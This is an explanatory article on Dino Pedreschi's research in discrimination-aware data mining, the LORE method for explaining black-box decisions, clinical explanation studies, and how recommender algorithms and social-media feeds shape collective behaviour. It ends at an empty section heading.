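# Dino Pedreschi on explainable, human-centred AI and AI's effects on society

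## Pedreschi's research and where its concerns began

Dino Pedreschi is an Italian computer scientist who works on data mining (the search for patterns in large datasets), explainable artificial intelligence and the effects of AI on society. According to the University of Pisa's *Dino Pedreschi* page, he received his doctorate there in 1987, did early research on logic programming and databases, and has been a full professor of computer science since 2000. He and Fosca Giannotti lead the Knowledge Discovery and Data Mining Laboratory, or KDD Lab, whose members come from the University of Pisa, Italy's National Research Council (CNR) and the Scuola Normale Superiore. The lab mines data about daily life, such as journeys, phone calls and shopping, and studies the harm that such mining can do. *Trustworthy AI at KDD Lab* (Giannotti, Guidotti and colleagues, 2023), which Pedreschi co-signed,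 groups the lab's work on AI ethics under explainability, fairness, privacy and trustworthiness, and adds a newer subject, the effect of AI systems on collective behaviour. Pedreschi has written nearly all of his research with others, so credit for most of these ideas is shared.

The terms "black-box model", "recommender" and "feedback loop" recur throughout Pedreschi's work. A black-box model is a decision system whose internal logic is secret or too complex for people to follow. For example, a credit-scoring system is a black box if it turns an applicant's details into a score that nobody at the bank can explain. A recommender is an algorithm that suggests content, products, routes or answers to users. Its suggestions influence users' choices, which then become data for its next round of training. This cycle is called a feedback loop.

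Human-centred AI means AI that supports the people who use it or live with its decisions, rather than replacing them. Pedreschi explained the term in the KDD Lab's *Dino Pedreschi interview @ Workshops to design a Human Centered AI roadmap*. He said AI should benefit both individuals and communities, which are "two very different things", since people who are clever individually can be "very stupid as a crowd". His examples were city traffic and democracy, where a good result depends on what everybody does together.

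### Discrimination-aware data mining

Pedreschi's concern with automated decisions goes back to work with two Pisa colleagues, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini. In *Discrimination-aware data mining*, Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) asked what happens when software extracts rules from a database of past decisions and an institution uses those rules to grant benefits or credit. The rules can be discriminatory in the sense of civil rights law, treating people worse for belonging to a group, whatever their individual merit. This can happen without anyone intending it. If employers have kept pregnant women out of certain jobs, pregnancy will be strongly associated with rejection in their records, and a model trained on those records may learn that association as a general rule. The example comes from the longer journal version, *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery* (Ruggieri, Pedreschi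 and Turini, 2010), which gives the full mathematics.

Pedreschi and his co-authors found that deleting a sensitive attribute, such as race, before training is inadequate to prevent discrimination whenever somebody can combine the remaining data with outside knowledge. If a lender records postcodes but not race, and most residents of one postcode belong to an ethnic minority, a rule that denies credit to that postcode will fall mainly on the minority. This practice, called redlining, long predates machine learning. Deleting the race column makes it harder to detect, because an auditor can no longer compare the groups directly.

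Ruggieri and colleagues therefore needed a way to measure the burden on a group, and a way to estimate it when the group is missing from the data. They began with rules of the form "if B, then C". The confidence of such a rule is the share of cases meeting condition B that also have outcome C. Here B is the context, for instance applying for credit in a particular city, and C is the decision, for instance a refusal. Adding a sensitive attribute A to the condition gives a narrower rule, "if A and B, then C". The measure, extended lift, is the ratio of the two:

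extended lift = confidence(A and B → C) ÷ confidence(B → C)

Their example uses invented figures for New York. The lender gives a bad credit rating, which can be read here as a refusal, to 25% of all applicants in the city and to 75% of black applicants. The extended lift is 75 ÷ 25 = 3. An analyst chooses a threshold, α, and a rule counts as discriminatory if its extended lift is at least α, so this rule is discriminatory when α is 3.

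The denominator of the extended lift covers everyone in the context, including the group in question, so the ratio understates the gap between that group and everyone else. Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants, 200 of them black, and refuses 250 people, 150 of them black. It refuses 75% of black applicants and 12.5% of the others, a sixfold difference, but the extended lift is 3 because the overall refusal rate is 25%. The lift does measure over-representation exactly, since black people make up 20% of the applicants and 60% of those refused. Ruggieri and colleagues proved that this ratio of shares always equals the extended lift. They also observed that it ties the measure to a general principle of anti-discrimination law, which concerns a group's representation among those denied a benefit.

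A ratio computed for only one outcome can also make a disparity look small. In one group of credit applicants, 96.3% received a good rating, compared with 84.6% of the women in the group who were not single. The extended lift for a good rating is therefore 0.88, a modest shortfall. But 3.7% of the whole group and 15.4% of those women received a bad rating, which gives an extended lift of about 4.15. For decisions with only two outcomes, Pedreschi and his co-authors proposed a stricter test that computes both ratios and keeps the larger.

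The same arithmetic can expose redlining in data that contain no information on race. In the New York illustration, the lender refuses 95% of applicants from neighbourhood 10451, and census data show that 80% of the people there are black. If applicants have the same racial mix as residents, about 80 of every 100 are black. The lender accepts only 5 of the 100, so even if all 5 are black, it has refused 75 of the 80 black applicants, or roughly 94%. That is about 3.7 times the citywide refusal rate of 25%.

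The evidence of discrimination comes from the comparison with the whole city. Within neighbourhood 10451, black applicants do about as badly as their neighbours, so a check confined to that district would reveal nothing wrong. The result depends heavily on the context someone chooses for the comparison.

Ruggieri and colleagues tried the method on the German credit dataset, a public collection of 1,000 bank customers with good or bad credit ratings. They flagged four groups: women who were not single, people over about 52, foreign workers, and unemployed or unskilled non-residents. Some of the rules they reported are these:

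| Group | Context | Bad rating in the group | Bad rating in the context | Extended lift | People in the group with a bad rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-single women | Savings unknown | 27% | 17.8% | 1.52 | 13 |
| Non-single women | Skilled job held for one to four years, owns real estate | 48% | 20% | 2.39 | 11 |
| Older people | In work for one to four years, two existing credits | 100% | 28% | 3.60 | 5 |
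| Older non-single women | Credit for a used car | 100% | 16.5% | 6.06 | 3 |
| Older people | In work for one to four years, large savings | 100% | 11% | 9 | 2 |

The search can find niches in which one group fares badly, even when overall averages hide them. No analyst could check every combination of age, sex, job and loan by hand. But the highest ratios are based on the fewest people. The last row describes 18 customers with large savings, two of whom received a bad rating, and both were older. At the most permissive setting, Pedreschi and his colleagues extracted about 20 million rules mentioning a flagged group from only 1,000 records. With that many rules, some will look striking by chance alone. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) partly addressed this problem by adding tests of statistical significance. It also extended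 the search to classifiers trained on biased decisions.

Significance tests do not settle whether a disparity is unjust. Older customers might differ from younger ones in income or repayment history, and extended lift ignores those differences unless the analyst builds them into the context. Mathematics also cannot supply the threshold α, which separates lawful from unlawful treatment. The lab has grown more cautious on this point. By 2023 computer scientists had proposed more than 20 definitions of fairness, and Giannotti and colleagues sided with critics who object to treating fairness as a number to optimise. They wanted the people concerned to take part in design and fairness tools to work alongside explanations.

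Explanations matter here because a statistical audit can reveal that a model burdens a group, but not why it turned down a particular applicant. Extended lift requires only the facts of each case and the decision, so an auditor can apply it to a black-box model without examining its inner workings.

### The projects and Pedreschi's part in them

That applicant's question is the subject of the XAI project, short for "Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making". Its official description, *Justifying AI decision making* on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, opens with an anecdote about a wealthy man who applies for a credit card and gets a very low limit. The bank teller cannot explain why, so the man asks the bank's executives and learns that an algorithm lowered his score. A long investigation finds that it did so because the previous owner of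 his house had bad credit. As with redlining, the bank used an address to judge a person, but in this case nobody could readily see that.

Giannotti heads the XAI project, according to CNR's *XAI* page. The European Research Council (ERC), which funds research led by individual scientists, awarded her €2.5 million over five years, according to the KDD Lab's *ERC Advanced Grant to Fosca Giannotti*. The project began in autumn 2019. The lab's project page, *Science and technology for the eXplanation of AI decision making*, gave September 2024 as the end date, but the work continued for another year. The final report, CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 5*, runs to 30 September 2025 and records about 150 publications and 14 doctoral theses.

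A conference biography, the AI Governance Workshop's *Dino Pedreschi*, describes him as a co-principal investigator. The publication list in CORDIS's *Science and technology for the explanation of AI decision making* gives a better idea of his contribution. He co-wrote the papers on explaining single decisions by rules, on merging many such explanations into a general one, and on how explanations affect people who take advice from a clinical AI system. Others in the team published a good deal without him, including several studies of skin-lesion diagnosis.

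HumanE-AI-Net, a European research network, aimed more broadly to develop AI that extends what people can do and respects their autonomy. The German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI) coordinated it under Paul Lukowicz. It ran from 1 September 2020 to 31 August 2024 with an EU contribution of about €12 million, according to CORDIS's project summary, *Początek nowej ery współpracy człowieka i sztucznej inteligencji*. CORDIS's *Making artificial intelligence human-centric* lists 59 participants besides the coordinator. They included universities and public institutes, such as ETH Zurich and France's CNRS, and companies such as Airbus, ING, Philips and Volkswagen. Much of the research was done in "microprojects", in which small multidisciplinary groups each tackled one narrow problem. One group built augmented-reality glasses that show surgeons a pancreatic tumour and the tissue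 around it during an operation.

Pedreschi led the University of Pisa's team, whose share of the money was €340,000 according to the university's *HumanE-AI-Net* page. He was also scientific director of the network's line on "Societal-aware AI", according to his AI Governance Workshop biography. This role is the closest to the distinction in his interview between AI that is human-centred for an individual, such as a tool that helps one surgeon, and AI's effects on society as a whole. He later studied those effects in his research on human-AI coevolution, the process in which people and algorithms continuously influence each other.

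Research of this kind requires data on how large numbers of people behave. SoBigData, a shared European research infrastructure, provides scientists with datasets, software and training for studying society through digital traces. Pedreschi is one of its founders, and Giannotti was coordinating its consortium when she won the XAI grant. In 2021 SoBigData joined the roadmap of the European Strategy Forum on Research Infrastructures, which lists the facilities that European governments regard as priorities.

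The corresponding programme in Italy is FAIR (Future Artificial Intelligence Research), which a non-profit foundation runs with money from the country's post-pandemic recovery plan. The KDD Lab's *Pedreschi Dino* page lists him as coordinator of Spoke 1, "Human-centered AI", one of FAIR's research strands. The lab's project listing, on its *Department of Computer Science, University of Pisa (DI-UNIPI)* page, gives FAIR's dates as January 2023 to December 2025.

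By late 2026, XAI and HumanE-AI-Net had finished and FAIR had passed its listed end date. The university still lists Pedreschi as a professor and co-director of the KDD Lab. He was also coordinator of Italy's National PhD in Artificial Intelligence, a programme under the University of Pisa and CNR, at the time of its *Welcome event* (2023). Undated biographies also list him as director of a doctoral programme in data science at the Scuola Normale and a member of the responsible-AI working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an intergovernmental body. The Scuola Normale Superiore's *PEDRESCHI, Dino* page lists a 2026 paper with Clara Punzi, Roberto Pellungrini, Mattia Setzu and Giannotti on systems in which people and AI models make decisions together.

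## Explaining the decisions of black-box models

The Pisa group set out its approach to explanation in *Open the Black Box* (Pedreschi, Giannotti and colleagues, 2018), a year before the XAI project began. The paper distinguishes two tasks. In explanation by design, a data scientist builds a model together with an explanation of its logic. In post-hoc explanation, an investigator reconstructs the logic of an existing model from its decisions, usually without access to its code or training data. Post-hoc explanation is harder, and its difficulty depends on whether the investigator can submit unlimited test cases or has only a sample of past decisions and an incomplete list of the features behind them.

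Explanation by design, in this sense, lets a data scientist train a neural network and supply a readable account of it as an extra check, so the model itself need not be readable. In one of the paper's examples, an image classifier seemed accurate, and only an explanation revealed that it told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background.

Pedreschi and his co-authors had also surveyed the existing explanation methods, and found them scattered and mostly tied to one kind of model. They wanted a model-agnostic method, one that works on any black box, and they wanted it to explain both single decisions and the whole model in logical rules. Its surrogate, a simple model trained to imitate the black box, should also have high fidelity, meaning that it often gives the same answer as the black box. No existing method did all of this. A single surrogate for a whole model tended to be either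 too crude or too large to read, while methods for single decisions did not explain the model as a whole.

They proposed explaining single cases first, then combining those explanations into more general ones. They assumed that logic is the best language for explanations and that similar cases have similar explanations, which can therefore be merged. They also assumed that the decision boundary, which separates the cases a model accepts from those it refuses, is probably simple near any one case, however complicated it is overall.

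The whole approach depends on that last assumption. The argument for it is that if every case in the training data lay beside a complicated boundary, the model would probably be overfitting, or learning quirks of its training data that do not generalise. Since the approach already assumes a good model that does not overfit, the boundary cannot be complicated near every case. But a good model could still have a complicated boundary around a few applicants, and those could include people with borderline cases, who have good reason to want an explanation. An outsider investigating a company's black box also cannot take for granted that the model is good.

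### How LORE explains one decision

In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) put the first half of this plan into practice with a method called LORE, which explains yes-or-no decisions about cases described in a table. In their example, a lender refuses a loan of 10,000 to a 22-year-old with no job and no car.

LORE starts by inventing similar applicants. It makes many copies of the case and alters them over ten generations with a genetic algorithm, a search procedure modelled on evolution. In each generation it swaps some values between records and replaces others at random, drawing on the values found in real data. It then scores every altered record and favours the best for the next round:

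score = (1 if the black box gives the wanted decision) + (1 − distance from the original case) − (1 if the record is identical to the original)

Distance runs from 0 to 1. An invented applicant at distance 0.1 scores 1.9 if the black box gives the wanted decision and 0.9 if it doesn't, while an unaltered copy scores at most 1. LORE runs this search twice, once for applicants the black box refuses and once for applicants it accepts. This produces about 1,000 neighbours, half refused and half accepted.

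LORE then trains a decision tree on these neighbours, using the black box's decisions as the answers to learn. A decision tree is a branching series of questions, such as whether the applicant is over 25, that ends in a decision. To explain the refusal, LORE follows the applicant's path through the tree and lists the conditions along it:

age 25 or under, no job, amount over 5,000 → refuse

To find the counterfactual rules, the method examines every path that ends in acceptance, counts the conditions the applicant fails on each, and keeps the paths with the fewest failures. In this example, it keeps two. The lender would grant the loan to an applicant over 25 who asked for 5,000 or less, or to one with a clerk's job and a car.

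Two earlier methods, LIME and Anchor, served as the comparison. LIME generates neighbours at random and fits a linear model to them, so its explanation is a list of weighted features. The user has to choose how many features to include. Anchor, an extension of LIME, produces a rule that is sufficient for the decision, but no counterfactuals.

### How well LORE imitates the black box

Guidotti and his co-authors used three public datasets: the 1,000 German bank customers, about 49,000 people from the "adult" dataset (where the outcome is income above or below $50,000), and more than 10,000 defendants scored by COMPAS, an American system that predicts reoffending. They trained a random forest, a neural network and a support vector machine on each dataset as black boxes. The table gives the share of cases in which the surrogate made the same decision as the black box about the person concerned.

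| Black box | German: LORE | German: LIME | COMPAS: LORE | COMPAS: LIME | Adult: LORE | Adult: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 92.5% | 88.0% | 94.1% | 82.6% | 90.1% | 82.4% |
| Neural network | 98.0% | 100% | 98.7% | 90.2% | 91.8% | 99.8% |
| Support vector machine | 100% | 96.6% | 99.7% | 90.0% | 98.5% | 98.7% |

LORE did better in six of the nine comparisons. Its lead was clearest on random forests, but even there the surrogate's predictions differed from the black box's for up to one person in ten. If the surrogate predicts acceptance for an applicant whose black-box result was a refusal, it cannot explain that refusal.

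LORE's fidelity across the whole neighbourhood was higher, averaging 0.993 out of 1, and varied less than LIME's. This figure overstates LORE's fidelity because it was measured on the same invented cases that the tree learned from. LORE's precision, the share of neighbours that a rule classifies correctly, was about as high as Anchor's, which is at least 95% by construction, and LORE's rules applied to more cases.

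These experiments also give some evidence about the assumption that the boundary is simple. When the researchers trained one tree to imitate a black box everywhere, its fidelity on the German data was 0.571, compared with 0.988 for LORE's local trees. On COMPAS the gap was smaller, 0.935 compared with 0.992, but the single tree was 12 levels deep, while the local trees averaged fewer than five.

Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2023) later ran a fairer test in *Co-design of Human-centered, Explainable AI for Clinical Decision Support*. Their method, Doctor XAI, applies the same sequence of neighbours, tree and rule to medical histories. They measured fidelity on invented patients not used to train the tree. Fidelity was 0.90 when they built the neighbourhood from the 10 most similar real patients and 0.86 when they used 30. A simple tree seems to work near a case and to get worse as the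 neighbourhood widens, as the assumption predicts.

LORE's counterfactual rules did much worse. Guidotti and colleagues changed each case just enough to satisfy a counterfactual rule and submitted it to the black box again. The black box agreed with the tree's new decision only 59% of the time. If these were loan applications, about two in five people who followed the rule exactly would get the wrong result. With other ways of generating neighbours, agreement was lower still, at 35% to 50%. A minimally changed case lies right beside the decision boundary, where a small error in the tree can put it on the wrong side. The advice can therefore fail even when the tree has high fidelity across the neighbourhood.

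### From single decisions to the whole model

A collection of local rules can be very long, since every case may contribute its own. *Open the Black Box* sketched a way to shorten it. The procedure repeatedly merges the two most similar rules into a more general one until a single rule remains. Similarity is judged by how far two rules cover the same records. The procedure then cuts the resulting tree of mergers at the level that best balances fidelity with a small number of rules.

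In a first trial on COMPAS, with a random forest as the black box, Pedreschi and colleagues reduced about 600 rules to about 50 with comparable fidelity. They called the result preliminary. The group later developed the idea into GLocalX, which also merges similar local rules step by step into a global explanation.

Merging can introduce claims that no local explanation made. Suppose one rule refuses credit when the credit balance is at most 200 and the checking balance at most 300, and another swaps the limits. The paper's generalisation lets the limits vary between 200 and 300 as long as they add up to 500. It therefore also refuses a customer with 250 in each, whom neither original rule covered. Somebody has to check such cases against the black box, so the decision about when to stop merging has to take fidelity into account.

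### The case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that people making high-stakes decisions should use readable models rather than explain black boxes. A surrogate that matched a black box perfectly would make the black box unnecessary, while an imperfect one gives some people wrong explanations that they cannot detect. Rudin also disputed the common belief that readable models must be less accurate. Her objection applied especially to tables of meaningful features such as income and age.

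In a later paper on LORE, *Stable and actionable explanations of black-box models through factual and counterfactual rules* (Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues, 2022), Pedreschi and his co-authors replied that Rudin's direction was very promising but "still in its infancy", and that opaque systems were already in use. This is a good reason to give auditors and customers tools for examining systems they did not choose, but a weaker reason for a bank to build a new black box.

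The paper's own figures give Rudin some support. Its four kinds of black box averaged 70% accuracy on new customers in the German credit data. Since 70% of the customers in that dataset are good risks, a bank could have matched this by approving everyone. One of the models may have done better than the average, but opacity seems to have added very little accuracy on these data.

### Unstable and misleading explanations

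LORE generates its neighbours partly at random, so two runs on the same applicant can give different reasons. In the 2018 experiments, the researchers explained each case ten times and measured how much the features in the rules overlapped, with 1 meaning identical sets. For neural networks and support vector machines, LORE was more consistent than Anchor, with average overlaps ranging from 0.69 to 0.87 across the datasets, compared with 0.32 to 0.79 for Anchor.

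The 2022 version addresses this by generating five separate neighbourhoods, training a tree on each and merging the five trees into one before extracting any rules. Averaging over several samples reduces the influence of chance in any one of them, and Guidotti and colleagues reported a large gain in stability. The program also submits each counterfactual to the black box and discards it if the decision does not change. This filters out the kind of failed counterfactuals produced in 2018, though some applicants may now get fewer suggestions, or none.

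Explanations can differ between methods as well as between repeated runs of the same method. In *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models*, the successor to the group's 2018 survey, Bodria, Giannotti and colleagues (2021) applied several methods to the same people in the adult dataset. LORE's rules concentrated on education, occupation, and capital gains and losses, and unlike the other methods' explanations, they left out family relationships. Each explanation may be a fair description of part of the model, but a person who received only one would not know which other factors appeared in the rest.

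Outside researchers have found other faults in LORE. According to *Local Universal Explainer (LUX)* (2023), which presents a rival method, LORE's invented data depart from the distribution of the original data and its rules tend to be too complicated. *Counterfactual Metarules for Local and Global Recourse* (2024) reports tests of the KDD Lab's own code, which in rare cases returned no rule at all. The code also treated categories as numbers, so a rule could require two exclusive categories at once, such as owning and renting the same home.

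Unrealistic neighbours also make a surrogate's explanations easier to manipulate. The 2022 version draws each feature independently, so it can generate a record of a 19-year-old with decades of work experience. A dishonest company could program its system to detect such records and treat them fairly while discriminating against real applicants. The surrogate would then accurately describe how the system treats the invented records, but not how it treats real people.

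LORE has no defence against this, since it assumes only that an investigator can query the black box at will. *Open the Black Box* proposes "watchdog platforms" on which people would pool the decisions they had actually received. It proposes them as a way to gather data on systems that outsiders cannot query, but they would also partly remedy this problem. A company cannot disguise those decisions, though there may be few of them close to any particular case.

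### Counterfactual rules as advice

A counterfactual rule describes how a model's output changes with its input. People may easily read such a rule as advice, but some are useless for that purpose. In one of the group's COMPAS examples, the model rates a black defendant under 40 with a previous offence as high risk. Under the counterfactual rules, it would give him a lower rating if he were over 40, or if he were white. According to the 2022 paper, a judge checking the system might want to know this, but the defendant cannot act on it.

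The 2022 version therefore lets users specify which features cannot change. In its loan example, a 22-year-old man with an income of 800 would get the loan if his income exceeded 900 or if he were a woman. If the user specifies that sex cannot change, only the rule about income remains. However, the remaining rules may require more changes.

Fixing some features does not show what happens when the others change. An applicant who finds a job will probably also have a higher income and may move house, but the rule does not account for these knock-on effects. The gap between a model's logic and real causes is even clearer in medical predictions. In one of Doctor XAI's explanations, a model predicts a heart attack because the patient has a history of coronary disease and angioplasty, and because the last visit did not include a diagnosis of diabetic nerve damage. This does not mean that nerve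 damage protects the heart. Pedreschi and colleagues recognised in 2018 that correlation would not be enough for some purposes, such as discrimination lawsuits, and called for research on causal rules. The 2022 method does not provide such rules, because it assumes that features are independent.

### Text and large language models

The 2022 version extended LORE to images and text. For text, it treats each word as a feature that is present or absent, and creates neighbours by deleting words. In one example, a neural network sorts messages from online discussion groups by topic. LORE lists the words that led the network to label a message "atheism", and the words whose absence would have changed the label to "christian". The shortened messages may not resemble anything a person would write, a weakness LORE shares with LIME.

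This work concerned classifiers, which choose from a fixed set of labels. A large language model writes open-ended answers, so someone must first define a decision boundary, such as the one between answering a request and refusing it. LORE could then link words in the request to refusals, but it would not explain how the model composed an answer or show whether the answer was true. It can also take up to 100,000 queries to produce one explanation with the paper's settings of five neighbourhoods, two searches for each, 500 records and 20 generations. That is manageable for a small credit model but would require a great deal of computation for a large language model.

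### Whether explanations help clinicians

High fidelity does not show that an explanation helps anybody, and the 2018 paper on LORE left testing with people to future work. Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues, including Pedreschi and Giannotti, ran such a test online with Doctor XAI for *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking* (2022). They recruited 31 healthcare workers and analysed the results of 28, of whom 20 were nurses and five doctors.

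Each participant read a patient's history and estimated the chance of a heart attack in the near future. The participant then saw the AI system's prediction and gave a final estimate. Everyone did this for two similar patients, once with the prediction alone and once with an explanation that highlighted the relevant diagnoses. The researchers measured the influence of the prediction by the "weight of advice":

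weight of advice = |final estimate − first estimate| ÷ |AI prediction − first estimate|

The AI prediction was always 100%. A nurse who started at 40% and moved to 58% would have covered 18 of the 60 points, a weight of 0.3. The median weight was 0.31 with an explanation and 0 without one, so at least half the participants did not move when they saw only the prediction. Yet the explanation did not significantly change their stated trust in the system, their confidence or their intention to use it.

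The 2023 paper reported a similar result for 41 of the 45 people recruited, with medians of 0.33 and 0.12. Stated trust again did not change significantly. The task was the same and some of the quoted comments are identical, so the paper appears to use an enlarged version of the first sample and should not count as an independent replication.

Both papers present the shift in estimates as a sign of greater implicit trust, but it could equally be a sign of over-reliance. The researchers chose only patients for whom the AI system was right, so the experiment could not show whether an explanation would also have drawn people towards a wrong prediction. Many participants disliked the explanations they followed, complaining of too much information and confusing diagnostic codes. One liked the idea of having more information but added, "I appear not to have grasped it". Panigutti and colleagues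 raised the possibility of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine, and suggested that participants may have been unaware of the influence on their estimates.

They then redesigned the display so that it starts with a plain-language sentence and shows the full history only on request. Ten members of their own team judged it easier to use, but no clinicians tested it. Participants had also wanted to know how reliable the predictions were, but the new display could not show this because the underlying model provided no measure of its own uncertainty.

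## How people and recommendation algorithms change each other

Pedreschi also contrasted clever individuals with stupid crowds in his interview for ReImagine, a video series. "A society full of individually intelligent people is not necessarily an intelligent society," he said. He complained that developers build AI with a "selfish attitude", to improve the individual, and that unexpected risks appear once a whole society uses it. In the KDD Lab interview, he said that with enough money and talent he would build a "platform for democracy". It would connect people to many different views of any controversial issue and help them become competent to decide about it, though he didn't say how it would work.

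### The feedback loop

*Human-AI coevolution* (Pedreschi, Pappalardo and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest account of these ideas. It calls on AI researchers and complexity scientists to study people and recommenders as a single system, because each keeps changing the other. Pedreschi wrote the original draft with Luca Pappalardo, Tina Eliassi-Rad, János Kertész and Alistair Knott, four of his 16 co-authors.

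After many rounds of the feedback loop, a platform's data no longer show what users would have chosen without recommendations. On a music service, for example, people play some songs partly because the recommender put them at the top of the screen, and the service then retrains the recommender on those plays.

Librarians, friends and television advertisements have long influenced people's choices. Pedreschi and colleagues argue that AI has magnified five aspects of this influence at once. Recommenders are pervasive, since every large platform uses them, and persuasive, since they tailor suggestions to each person. Their influence is traceable, as platforms record both the suggestion and the response. It is also fast, because recommenders are retrained with little or no human oversight, and complex, because users and products interact a huge number of times. None of the five aspects is entirely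 new, so the argument depends on their combination and scale.

A recommender can affect individuals and the whole population in opposite ways. Suppose ten people each buy a different book, and then all ten also buy the same bestseller because a recommender suggested it. Each person now reads more widely, but the bestseller makes up half of the group's purchases, up from none. The coevolution paper cites studies of online shops that found this pattern.

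The paper's clearest example is navigation apps. In 2017, Google Maps, Waze and Apple Maps sent drivers off congested highways and through Leonia, a small New Jersey town with narrow, hilly streets. Traffic became so bad that residents could not get out of their driveways.

This can happen even if every driver gets good advice. Suppose the highway takes 30 minutes, and the route through town takes 20 minutes plus one minute for every 20 cars on it. An app that gives each driver the quickest route will send cars through town until there are 200 of them, when that route also takes 30 minutes. The detour then saves nobody any time, but residents still have 200 cars on their streets.

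"Human-AI Coevolution" proposes extending human-centred AI to society-centred AI, which also takes into account effects on the whole community, such as the traffic jam in Leonia. It adds that understanding the feedback loop will require new scientific methods, and that managing it will require legal and political action as well as better technology.

### A simulation of opinions online

Six years earlier, Pedreschi, Giannotti and Kertész had worked with Alina Sîrbu, the first author, on a simple mathematical model of one such collective effect. *Algorithmic bias amplifies opinion fragmentation and polarization* (2019) models what happens to public opinion when a platform mostly brings like-minded people together.

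They started from an existing "bounded confidence" model, in which people influence each other only if they already roughly agree. Each of 500 simulated people has an opinion between 0 and 1. The program repeatedly picks two people, and if their opinions differ by no more than a tolerance, ε, both adopt the average. Otherwise, neither opinion changes. With a tolerance of 0.32, people at 0.3 and 0.5 would both move to 0.4, while people at 0.3 and 0.7 would keep their opinions.

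In the original model, everyone is equally likely to meet. Sîrbu and her co-authors added an algorithm that favours similar partners. Once the program has picked person i, the probability that it picks person j depends on the distance d between them:

probability of j = d(i, j)^−γ ÷ the sum of d(i, k)^−γ over every other person k

The parameter γ is the strength of the algorithm's bias. Take two possible partners at distances of 0.1 and 0.4. When γ is 0, both have a weight of 1, so the program is equally likely to pick either. When γ is 1, the weights are 1 ÷ 0.1 = 10 and 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5, so the program is four times as likely to pick the closer partner. When γ is 1.6, it is about nine times as likely.

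The bias split populations that would otherwise have agreed. With a tolerance of 0.32, the original model ends in consensus, but with the bias the average number of opinion groups rose to nearly two at a γ of 1.6. With a tolerance of 0.35, a second group began to appear at a γ of about 1.3. Populations with a tolerance of 0.2 already formed two groups without any bias and moved towards three with it. These are averages over 100 runs, weighted by group size so that a tiny group hardly counts. An even split counts as two groups, while a split of 400 to 100 counts as about 1.5.

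Where consensus did form, it took much longer. With a tolerance of 0.4, the number of interactions grew roughly as exp(γ^3.4). By that estimate, consensus takes nearly three times as long at a γ of 1 as with no bias, and about 140 times as long at 1.6. The closer two people's opinions already are, the less a successful conversation between them reduces the population's total disagreement, so progress is slow when the algorithm mostly pairs people who nearly agree. This slowdown occurred even when everybody was willing to listen to everybody else, so it doesn't depend on the assumption that people ignore distant views.

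People in this model can only move towards each other, so neither their total disagreement nor the range of their opinions can exceed its starting level. The "polarization" in the paper's title therefore means that the bias leaves people further apart than they would have been without it. Sîrbu and colleagues left out arguments that drive people apart, and noted that if such arguments matter, keeping opponents away from each other might help consensus.

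Later work has given mixed support to the model's assumptions. Luan, Ancona and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying opinion homophily in online social networks*, compared real networks on Reddit and Twitter with randomly rewired versions. The opinions of a user's contacts were more concentrated than chance would produce, especially among accounts the user followed. The formula with γ suggests that contact should fall off smoothly with distance in opinion, but it did not do so in the same way across datasets. The data also don't show how much of the clustering came from algorithms and how much from users' own preferences.

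A different starting point can reverse the result. In *Mass media impact on opinion evolution in biased digital environments*, Valentina Pansanella, Sîrbu, Kertész and Giulio Rossetti ran an extended version of the model on a real Twitter network of Italians arguing about footballers taking the knee at Euro 2020, and the algorithmic bias made the simulated discussion less polarised.

### What happens when researchers change real feeds

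Field experiments can test whether feeds affect opinions outside a simulation. Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023) ran the one closest to the 2019 model, reported in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*. During the 2020 US election, they reduced content from like-minded sources by around a third in the feeds of about 23,000 users, which is rather like lowering γ. They detected no effect on eight measures of political attitudes, including hostility to the other party. In a companion study, Andrew Guess and colleagues replaced the ranked feeds on Facebook and Instagram with chronological ones. Users spent less time on the platforms and saw different political content, but their attitudes didn't detectably change.

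These results are evidence against the idea that like-minded feeds are a strong, quickly reversible cause of polarisation. They are weaker evidence about how people formed their views, because the participants had already used the ranked feeds before the experiments began.

For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023. Turning the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes, as had also been found on Facebook. But people who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became somewhat more conservative. They were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues such as immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump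 unacceptable. Neither switch affected party loyalty or hostility to the other side.

A feedback loop like the one the coevolution paper describes probably explains the asymmetry. X's algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some users began to follow those accounts. Those choices continued to determine what they saw without the algorithm, and their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had never switched. However, people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ from other users in ways the researchers couldn't measure, which might explain part of the asymmetry.

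Another experiment on X did change hostility between parties, by selecting posts for their content. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, gave 1,256 users a browser extension that reordered their feeds for a week. A language model identified posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes. Participants felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a 100-degree scale when the extension pushed these posts down, and 2.5 degrees colder when it added more of them. The changes were small, but Piccardi and colleagues calculated that each equalled at least three years of the long-term trend in these feelings in the United States.

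The effect came from hostile posts, whereas the 2019 model is about how similar people's opinions are. A platform could therefore make matters worse by showing users more opposing views, if those views were expressed as insults.

All these experiments changed the feeds of only a small share of users. They therefore miss any effect of ranking on what people write, as Smitha Milli and colleagues point out when discussing the Meta study in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. If angry posts get more attention, politicians and journalists may write more of them, and a participant with a chronological feed will still see those posts.

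### Restaurants in a feedback loop

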